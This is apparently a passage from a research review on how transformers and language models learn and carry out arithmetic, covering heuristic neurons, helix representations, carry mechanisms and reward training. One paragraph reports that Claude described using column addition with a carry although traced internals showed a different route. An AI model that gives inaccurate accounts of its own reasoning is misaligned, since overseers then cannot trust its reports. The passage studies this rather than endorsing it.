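In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a general account of when transformers can extend a task to longer inputs. It uses RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform. According to *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026), they conjectured that a transformer can extend a task this way if a sufficiently simple RASP program solves it.

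A program that finds the digit with the same label stays the same at any length, while one that has to work out how far away the partner digit is needs extra calculation. The conjecture therefore fits the success of column labels, but it is less useful for predicting what a particular network will do. Training may not find a simple program even when one exists, and the fragile results for addition suggest that this happens often.

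The lengths in the training data also matter. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) argues that a few long strings can be more useful for training than many short ones. This makes intuitive sense for arithmetic, since the rule "look three tokens ahead" works for every two-digit sum but fails on sums of other lengths.

#### Repeating one small step

Another approach is to let the number of calculation steps grow with the problem. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps for a longer sum without outputting intermediate work. It then needs a way to determine when to stop. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) addresses this problem, with models trained on binary additions of fewer than 20 digits and tested on additions of up to 60.

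In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication looks hard only because researchers write the numbers in a row and ask a transformer for the answer. In long multiplication, each step involves only nearby digits. Wei therefore laid out the product of each pair of binary digits, one from each number, on a grid and trained a neural cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly updates every cell using the same rule and the cell's immediate neighbours.

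The automaton had only 321 weights. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, and it solved every test problem exactly, up to numbers of 4,096 binary digits. Numbers of that length required about 4,100 repetitions of its update. Transformers with the same grid learned to predict a single update perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to repeat it on larger grids. An error too small to notice in one update can ruin a calculation with thousands of updates. The automaton avoided this by rounding every cell to a whole number after each update.

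Wei's result is strong evidence that multiplication doesn't need a large network or long training examples, but much weaker evidence about how a learner moves from heuristics to an exact procedure. Wei had already multiplied the digits, arranged the products so that a local rule would work, and supplied the correct next state of the grid for every training example. The network had to learn one step of long multiplication but did not have to discover that repeating this step would solve the problem.

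## Inspecting language models that answer directly

Language models encounter arithmetic problems scattered through ordinary text, without the ordered exercises or intermediate targets that help small networks learn to carry. Many can still directly complete "226 − 68 =" with 158. Researchers look inside the trained models to find out how.

### Finding the parts that produce the answer

Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had received extra training on arithmetic. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". Every number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model had to produce the answer in one pass through its layers.

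The researchers found the circuit by activation patching. They patched one attention head or one layer's neurons at a time. With activity from 21 + 17 patched into 226 − 68, the effect on the two answers is

E = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

P is the probability of an answer before the replacement, and P* is its probability after. Suppose the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers the probability of 158 from 90% to 60%. E is ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. A part that is not involved in the calculation scores about 0.

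In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, neurons in the first layer add information about each number. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, the equals sign. From layer 16 onwards, neurons at that position produce the answer. Probes could read the answer accurately only there, and only from layer 16.

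Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. To check that the circuit was nearly complete, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside it with its average over many problems. The circuit alone kept 90% to 98% of the full model's performance, depending on the operation. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough to keep performance high.

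### Rules that favour 158

A neuron is more active on some inputs than on others, and its activity raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of the important neurons for pairs of numbers up to 300, many showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, so it responds to 226 − 68 and helps raise the score of 158.

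Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. In subtraction, neurons that respond to equal numbers can make 0 a more likely answer. The table illustrates how such rules could select 158. The researchers found rules of these types, but the table's selection of rules and their equal scores are invented.

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
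| The answer ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Some neurons respond to only one of the numbers. The rule "the first number is even" applies to 226 − 68, but it can't favour any answer by itself, because the result could be any number if the second number is unknown. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons supply information to later ones. If so, the rules are partly ordered, since some depend on the output of others.

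A program matched neurons to rules. If n problems fit a rule, the program took the n problems to which the neuron contributed most and accepted the match if at least 60% of them fit the rule. It found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. About one problem in a hundred has an answer that ends in 64, so a neuron is very unlikely to match that rule by chance. But half of all problems have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would score about 50% on that rule. Some of the 91% may therefore match their labels only loosely, and the ablation experiments are better evidence.

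### Switching off the rules

The researchers switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule, then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not, all of which it had solved before. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 points. For most rules, it fell more on the problems that fit. Other rules still supported the right answer, which may explain why accuracy did not fall further.

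Another experiment switched off a different set of neurons for each problem. For 226 − 68, this would mean the neurons for rules that apply to 226, 68 or the answer, 158. In all four models, this reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply, so the labels capture something the models use.

These experiments don't show that the rules contribute independently. If the "150 to 180" neurons were one part of a larger ordered calculation, switching them off would also harm subtractions with answers in that range.

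The account explains mistakes less well. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues expected problems that the model got wrong to have fewer matching neurons, but on average they had more. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on those problems, but this finding doesn't explain why.

### Symbols, words and code

A model that has learned rules about numbers should be able to use them when a problem is not written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They listed the most important neurons for each format, then kept those on all three lists.

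In Llama-3-8B, these shared neurons were nearly enough for addition and subtraction, as long as attention and the earlier layers stayed intact. Switching them off made performance fall rapidly, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The model got some calculations wrong in symbols but right in another format. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of these additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

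Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But the neurons whose activity they copied are in the later layers, where the model may already have computed the answer in the successful attempt. Copying that answer could repair a failure regardless of its cause. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the formats share the neurons that output the answer than that they share the whole method of finding it.

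On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped more than expected by chance. That share was 53.9% for addition and 20–25% for the other operations.

Accuracy also depended heavily on format. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems, so failure in one format doesn't mean the model lacks a method.

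### How the heuristics develop during training

Researchers can't tell from a finished model whether its heuristics replaced an earlier method, so Nikankin and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B at intervals of 10,000 training steps, starting at step 23,000.

Among the finished model's heuristic neurons, the share that already matched the same rule rose gradually across the earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their rule until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed to performance. The earlier checkpoints also had other heuristic neurons, but these contributed less and gradually disappeared.

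The researchers then tested whether an earlier mechanism had coexisted with the heuristics. At each checkpoint, they switched off 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer that matched rules for the problem being tested. With 25 per layer switched off, accuracy was close to zero at every checkpoint. Switching off random neurons from the important group reduced accuracy much less. They found no competing mechanism and no sudden change from one method to another.

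Pythia seems to have gradually accumulated more rules of the same kind. This differs from grokking, in which a general solution overtakes memorised answers. The gradual change resembles the overlapping waves in children's development, except that children's waves involve different strategies.

#### What the checkpoints leave open

With numbers up to 300, the fully trained Pythia-6.9B got 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, but half of those had the answer 0 because the researchers ignored remainders. Since the model never reached exact arithmetic, the study can't show what happens to heuristics when a model does.

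The record also begins at step 23,000, about a sixth of the way through training. Nikankin and colleagues started there because no earlier checkpoint did well at arithmetic. But a method can begin to form before accuracy rises, as it did in Lumbantobing and Situngkir's network. Pythia could have started by memorising answers, or acquired its first rules suddenly, before step 23,000, and the record would not show it.

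The ablation test can detect a competing mechanism only if that mechanism works without the heuristic neurons, because one that used some of those neurons would fail along with the heuristics.

The researchers also could not test longer numbers without changing how the model received them, because every number was a single token. The findings may not hold for models that use one token per digit.

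### Rough size and last digit

Researchers at Anthropic used another method to study the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that people can interpret, and traced how these features influence one another as the model answers a single prompt.

For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get an answer ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the answer without carrying a 1, as with the two partial rules for 47 + 38.

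The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model therefore uses a stored fact about last digits to predict the year.

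When someone asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the column method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations, but learn to do arithmetic without them. Children's reports of their strategies can also be wrong, but in Siegler's 1987 study they fit the solution times. Researchers would need a similar check before using a model's explanation as evidence of its strategy.

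Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Claude's explanation could therefore be partly right if the model performs a carry in the part the researchers couldn't see, although nothing they traced supports that explanation.

### Numbers on a helix

Small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on circles and add them by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models do something similar for ordinary addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99.

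Parts of a model's activity repeat at regular intervals as the number increases. Activity that repeats every 10 numbers, for instance, carries information about the last digit. Researchers call these patterns Fourier features, after the mathematics for breaking a signal into regular waves. In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that they were critical for addition in a version of GPT-2 further trained on arithmetic.

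Kantamneni and Tegmark combine these waves with a straight line that tracks the size of the number. A circle and a line together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. Their version has one line and four circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The table shows how a model could use this to add 47 and 38. On each circle, the model adds the two angles and subtracts 360° if the total reaches a full turn.

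| Part of the helix | 47 | 38 | Sum | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |
| Circle of 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Circle of 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Circle of 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | It ends in 85 |
| Line | 47 | 38 | 85 | Its size is 85 |

The line alone would be enough if the model represented numbers with perfect precision. But if its activity is noisy, combining the line and circles can reduce errors. Neighbouring numbers are easier to tell apart on the circle of 10, where they are 36° apart, than on the circle of 100, where they are only 3.6° apart. The line is still needed to tell 85 from 185, because these numbers have the same position on every circle.

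#### Testing the helix

The researchers patched activity for the first number of one sum into a run on another sum, then measured how much this raised the score of the first sum's answer. In GPT-J, the original activity raised the score by up to 8.34. A fitted helix, which needs only nine values per number, raised it by up to 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of values reached 6.13, and a polynomial reached 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect.

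This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to represent the numbers it adds. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it may not be the model's only way of representing numbers.

The evidence on how GPT-J adds the numbers is less complete. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model produces the sum's helix with the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate that calculation.

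Finding a helix for the sum doesn't show that the model computed the sum by rotation, because neurons that respond to the answer's size, last digit and parity could together produce activity with the same shape. The sum's helix also had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

### Digits and carries

Column addition needs separate digits and a carry between them. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, even though both models process a three-digit number as one token. They got similar results with Gemma 2 9B, which uses one token per digit.

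In one test, researchers had a model solve 347 + 231 but replaced the activity of its ones-digit neurons with their activity from 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, taking its last digit from 773, the answer to the second sum. In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The figures for the 70B model were about half as high.

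Baeumel and colleagues present this as evidence that models add in a structured way, rather than only by heuristics. But none of the sums in these experiments had a carry, so each digit of the answer depended only on its own column, and separate rules for each digit would pass the test just as column addition would. The groups were also large, covering about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B on average, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

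Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found signs that Llama-3-8B does not represent the digits of an answer fully separately. He changed single digits of an answer, for example turning 423 into 453, by adjusting the model's activity at the last position. But an adjustment for the tens digit learned with one hundreds digit usually failed with another unless he first rotated it in a particular way.

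#### A carry with a decimal point

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly studied carries in Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit. The model added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer from left to right, so it had to work out the carry from each column before writing that column's digit.

They propose that the model estimates how much the columns to the right add up to, then rounds down to get the carry. If r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on, the quantity it estimates is

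Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry makes 6. In 141 + 131 + 130, the tens add up to 10 and the ones to 2, so Φ is only 1.02. The carry is again 1, but a small underestimate of Φ would make it 0.

The error in the estimate can be modeled as a random draw from a bell curve, much as psychologists model error in the approximate number system. The noise that best fitted Qwen's mistakes had a standard deviation of about 0.05. At that level, the chance of a wrong carry is almost zero when Φ is 1.51 but about 34% when it is 1.02. Qwen's errors did cluster where Φ was near a whole number, and the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in its error rate.

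A different heuristic could produce a similar pattern. When Φ is close to a whole number, the carry often depends on columns further to the right. A model that looked only at the next one or two columns, like one of the small networks that Qiu and colleagues trained, would also make many of its mistakes in those cases. Comparing problems with the same Φ but different numbers of relevant columns would help separate the two explanations.

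Carries seem to be the main weak point. Qwen got 86% of the digits right on its own. Wen and colleagues then used probes to read the column total and the carry from its activity, and used these values to correct the answer. Accuracy rose to 96% when they supplied the true carry and used the probe only for the column total, but only to 90.5% when they supplied the true total and used the probe for the carry.

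Shifting the model's activity in its last layer towards a higher carry raised the digit it wrote. A smaller shift was enough when the activity was already close to the boundary between two digits. But the last layer comes just before the output, so the shift may have affected the choice of digit rather than a carry.

### One mechanism at different levels?

The bag of heuristics, the two paths and the helix all combine information about the size of the answer with information about its digits or remainders. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark.

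A neuron that uses the circle of 2 can respond to even numbers, and one that uses the line or the circle of 100 can respond to a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves with periods such as 2 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with these descriptions, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance. "Responds to even numbers" and "uses the circle of 2" could therefore describe the same neuron.

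One of the subtraction neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B responds to answers divisible by 8. The helix's circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, can't by themselves produce a pattern that repeats every 8. Either this model has circles that the helix leaves out, or the neuron uses some other kind of information.

The accounts disagree about whether the model first forms the sum and then uses it to choose an answer. In the helix account, layers 14 to 18 form the sum and layers 19 to 27 use it to choose the answer. In the bag-of-heuristics account, each neuron can respond to the original numbers and support suitable answers without using the sum. Researchers could test this by changing the helix for the sum halfway through the model. The later neurons should all shift to match the new sum if they depend on it, but many should not if they depend on the original numbers.

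Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments suggest that at least GPT-J computes the sum as an intermediate step, because a helix representing only the sum could substitute for much of the activity at the last position. But many small rules could have produced that sum, in which case the first of the calculation's two ordered stages would itself be a bag of heuristics. Sasaki and colleagues likewise allow that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

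The helix method would be an exact procedure for numbers within a model's range if the model carried it out perfectly. On sums of two numbers below 100, however, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98%. These scores could come from an exact method with noisy steps or from heuristics that usually agree on the right answer.

Studying how the helix develops during training could help settle whether it or the heuristics came first. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined only finished models, and Nikankin and colleagues tracked the heuristics but not the helix. For their small multiplication network, Satariyan and colleagues suggest tracking the carry ring during training to see whether it forms before the network solves the hard columns. Researchers could do the same with the helix for the sum in Pythia, starting well before step 23,000. If the heuristics came first, and accuracy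 rose only once later layers began to depend on a shared sum, that would be evidence that separate heuristics had become steps in an ordered calculation.

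## Written reasoning and post-training

A language model that can't multiply 62 by 79 directly may still manage it by writing out the steps, as a pupil might on paper. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the prompt showed Qwen3-8B how to lay out a long multiplication. The model correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training with rewards, it wrote the same two products and the right total.

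It looks like the model could already follow the procedure and became more accurate at one step. One example isn't enough to establish that, and researchers disagree about whether reward training ever does more than make a model more accurate at procedures it can already follow.

### How writing adds steps

Like the small networks trained on written steps, a language model can do more sequential work by writing out steps than in a single pass through its layers. In Olmo-3-7B, which has 32 layers, if a carry forms in layer 20, only the remaining 12 layers can use it in that pass. If the model writes the carry down, all 32 layers can use it in the next pass. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing anything down.

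Writing also stops small errors from building up, because a carry that may be slightly off inside the network is written as exactly 0 or 1. Wei's multiplication network similarly rounded every cell after each update. However, a wrong digit stays in the text, where every later step can use it.

A model can check each step of its reasoning and retry the ones that fail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that extra retries make the model less likely to get stuck but don't reduce the share of accepted steps that are wrong. If one accepted step in a hundred is wrong, a 100-step calculation will be free of errors only about 37% of the time, however many retries the model gets.

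### Rewards for correct answers

Post-training often has three stages. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and finally receives rewards for answers that a program can check. In the last stage, the model tries its own paths to an answer, and training makes the paths that reach correct answers more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this stage needs no demonstration of the right path.

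In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model attempts each problem several times. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, so the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt scores 0.75 above average, so training makes its tokens more probable, while each wrong attempt scores 0.25 below average, so its tokens become less probable. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

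The children in Siegler and Jenkins's study also learned after each problem whether their answer was right. With this kind of feedback, a heuristic that works on all the training problems earns full reward, so rewards push a model towards an exact procedure only if its heuristics fail on some of those problems. The feedback also rewards everything written before a right answer, including mistakes that happened to cancel out.

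### Olmo-3 before and after reward training

The developers of Olmo-3 published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three checkpoints of the 7B Instruct model on 384 two-, four- or six-digit addition problems. Each checkpoint attempted each problem twice, once giving only the answer and once writing out its reasoning. The table includes only problems where the checkpoint finished both attempts within 2,048 tokens.

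| Checkpoint after training on | Problems compared | Answer only (% right) | Written steps (% right) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 383 | 79.1 | 84.1 | +5.0 |
| Preferences | 312 | 83.3 | 80.8 | −2.6 |
| Rewards | 291 | 86.9 | 93.1 | +6.2 |

Only the gain after reward training was statistically significant, but its difference from the gain after training on examples could easily be due to chance. On the 290 problems that both of these checkpoints finished, written steps added 6.2 points for the reward-trained model and 2.4 for the example-trained one, a difference of 3.8 points (95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 9.7, p = .255).

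The second column of the table matters as much as the accuracy figures. Of the 128 six-digit problems, the example-trained model finished 127 both ways, and the reward-trained model only 63. Dalton found that the reward-trained model sometimes failed to stop even with a very large token limit. If every missing problem counted as wrong, the reward-trained model would score about 71% with written steps, compared with 84% for the example-trained model. A model that doesn't finish a problem has not carried out the procedure, so the 93.1% describes only how well the reward-trained model does when it finishes.

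#### Reading the carry and swapping it

At the end of the prompt, probes reading the models' internal activity identified the carry into a column with 71.1% accuracy in the example-trained model and 73.8% in the reward-trained one. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57.3% of the time, and two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning the probes did little or no better than that. Reward training doesn't seem to have made carries much easier to read, though the signal was modest in both models. The comparison used only problems that both models finished, and more than half of those had two digits.

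Dalton then tested whether the models use this information. He took pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column and swapped part of the internal activity between them. If the swap changes the carry, one digit of the answer should change and the others should stay the same.

One method learns from examples which part of the activity to swap. On 64 new pairs, it produced the complete predicted answer once in the example-trained model (1.6%) and eight times in the reward-trained model (12.5%). The other method, activation patching, replaced the activity at the eight tokens just before the model worked on the column. It never produced the predicted answer in either model.

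Patching carries worked far better in Satariyan and colleagues' small multiplication network than in Olmo-3. Olmo-3 may spread the carry over many tokens and layers, or Dalton may have looked in the wrong places. If the model has already written the carry, it may also be able to read it again from the text, so changing a few nearby tokens wouldn't remove it.

An experiment in which Dalton blocked the model's attention to parts of its own reasoning gives some support for this. Blocking the statement that used a carry was no more disruptive than blocking a random one. Blocking both that statement and the one that produced the carry disrupted the reward-trained model more than blocking a random pair. But this also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain all the disruption.

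#### Reading another checkpoint's reasoning

The checkpoints differed more clearly in the reasoning they wrote. On 77 problems, Dalton had each of the three complete an answer from its own reasoning or from that of one of the others. All three were more accurate with the reward-trained model's reasoning than with reasoning from either of the other two, and accuracy depended little on which checkpoint completed the answer.

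A separate test used 100 easier problems with two or four digits. The example-trained model got 89% right when given its own reasoning and 96% when given the reward-trained model's. The reward-trained model got 91% right with the example-trained model's reasoning and 95% with its own. On problems this easy, both models did better with the reward-trained model's reasoning than with the example-trained model's, but they did best with none, scoring 99% and 98% respectively.

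This is partly because the models tend to follow written reasoning. In ten cases, the example-trained model's reasoning led to a wrong answer, although both models could answer correctly without it. When given that reasoning, the example-trained model repeated the wrong answer in all ten cases and the reward-trained model in seven. The models may also have copied an answer from finished reasoning without following the steps.

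Dalton's other results don't fit a column procedure well. Accuracy was highest, at 97% to 100%, on problems in which a carry passes through every column, and lowest, at 66% to 74%, on problems whose digits look as if they will produce a long chain of carries but don't. If the model were using a column procedure and sometimes slipping, long chains should be harder. They may be easy because they have a regular form that the model has seen before. Dalton searched the post-training data and found only one of the four-digit test sums, 9999 + 1.

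### Does reward training create procedures or select them?

Researchers often approach this question by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt is independently right with probability a, the probability of at least one right answer in K attempts is 1 − (1 − a)^K. A model that is right 1% of the time has about a 72% chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the sceptical case made by Yue and colleagues. Reward-trained models do better than the models they started from when each gets one attempt at a problem, but with many attempts the original models catch up or even overtake them. On this view, reward training only raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce.

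Giving a model many attempts at an arithmetic problem is a poor test of whether it has a procedure, because a learner whose heuristics leave ten possible answers will almost certainly hit the right one within 128 guesses. The average score on a first attempt can also mislead. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem gets the same average as one that always solves half the problems and never the rest, but only the first will solve nearly everything with more attempts. Liu and colleagues saw such differences when they gave reasoning models 32 attempts at sums and products of up to ten digits.

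#### Telling the original model when to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the sceptical view more directly by trying to reproduce a trained model's abilities in the original model. They grouped the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, based on the model's internal activity. These types can include checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type, they found a change to the original model's activity that triggered the same kind of reasoning.

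The researchers then let the original model write, and wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers applied the change for the type of reasoning the trained model was using. Across three sets of mathematics problems, this combination recovered about 76% of the gap between the original and trained models' scores for four reward-trained models, although it changed only about 5–12% of the tokens.

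For four models trained to imitate the written reasoning of another model, the method recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones. The first conclusion has better support, because high recovery is hard to explain if the original model lacked the abilities, while low recovery could also mean that the method fails to capture them.

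Even the 76% depends on the trained model, which has to run alongside the original model to show where the two disagree. The researchers also chose the changes to make the original model predict the trained model's next token. The abilities in question are broad habits of reasoning, so an original model could have all of them and still lack a particular procedure or carry it out unreliably.

#### A task the model could never do

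Column addition is a poor test of whether rewards can create a procedure, because language models have been trained on many explanations of it. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented. In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts a strip of coloured squares only if the strip contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

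When the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, the model learned nothing because none of its attempts succeeded. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 training steps, with almost no complete solutions. Next, they used partial credit as a warm-up, then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

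Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but this model was failing at its training problems too, unlike the networks that grokked modular addition. During the long flat stretch, training was still searching for a solution that worked.

This is the strongest evidence here that reward training can produce a procedure that a model didn't use before. The original model may still have had a tiny chance of finding such a procedure. With a chance of one in 100,000 per attempt, it would quite likely fail all 12,800 attempts. Training used 768 attempts per step, so 450 steps gave the model about 346,000 chances to succeed, after the warm-up had improved its odds. Partial credit also gave it more information than whether its answer was right. Sun and colleagues accept that on easier tasks or with weaker training, rewards mainly sharpen what a model can already do.

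#### New wholes from old parts

The two sides may be counting different things. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training creates new abilities by making the model more reliable at sub-tasks it can already solve and by combining those sub-tasks. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, so even 128 attempts will usually fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 60% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but it almost never produced the complete solution.

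Qwen3-8B's answer to 62 × 79 already contained the procedure and both products before reward training, and the final addition improved afterward. Dalton's results are consistent with this, since carries were about as readable before reward training as after it, while the written reasoning improved. But his checkpoints differ in both training data and type of training, so rewards may not have caused the improvement.

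Models can also choose among several procedures. To multiply 47 by 38, a model can split one number and add 47 × 30 to 47 × 8, work in columns, or multiply 47 by 40 and subtract 94. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured splitting the numbers. Extra training towards a single method made them less accurate, which the researchers take as a sign that the models already choose well between methods. Children who know the column algorithm also keep choosing among strategies. But the models' lower accuracy could instead reflect general damage from the extra training. In another experiment, arithmetic training lowered a small model's accuracy at following instructions by 16 points.

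### How well do current models calculate?

The answer depends on whether a model may write out steps or use a calculator.

#### Answers without written steps

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested how accurately models multiply two four-digit numbers when they answer immediately. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 33.2%, though the researchers warn against ranking models by these figures. By comparison, Bai and colleagues' small transformers scored less than 1% with ordinary training.

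Smaller models still make many mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models almost 17,000 multiplications, and the models got between 25% and 61% right. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. Its wrong tens digits had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. A model with good information about size and parity but poor information about the exact digit would make such mistakes. But the parity pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

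Long sums are hard for larger models too. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked models from 2025 and earlier to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. In most of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model either shifted one number sideways by a few places or got a carry wrong next to a column that added up to 9 or 10.

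These carry errors seemed to occur independently, each with about the same probability, as we would expect from a column procedure with occasional slips. We would also expect errors at 9 and 10 from a model that estimates the carry and rounds it, as Wen and colleagues propose for Qwen3-4B. A reasoning model may also work through steps before it replies, even when told to write just the answer.

#### Answers with written steps

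In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (October 2026) reported a harder test, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens but could not use tools. Out of 220 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199 problems, and most of their failures came from running out of tokens. The very small Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 without written steps and 3 with them, so written steps help only a model that can carry them out.

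The test had 20 sums of 300 digits and 20 of 1,000, or 26,000 columns in total. If each of GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers came from a single slip, it made about one slip in 8,700 columns. Neither remembered answers nor rules about the size and last digits of whole numbers can explain this accuracy. In an *LLM Mental Math* check from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right. This is weaker evidence, because the check repeated seven problems five times and some, such as 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, may have appeared in the training text.

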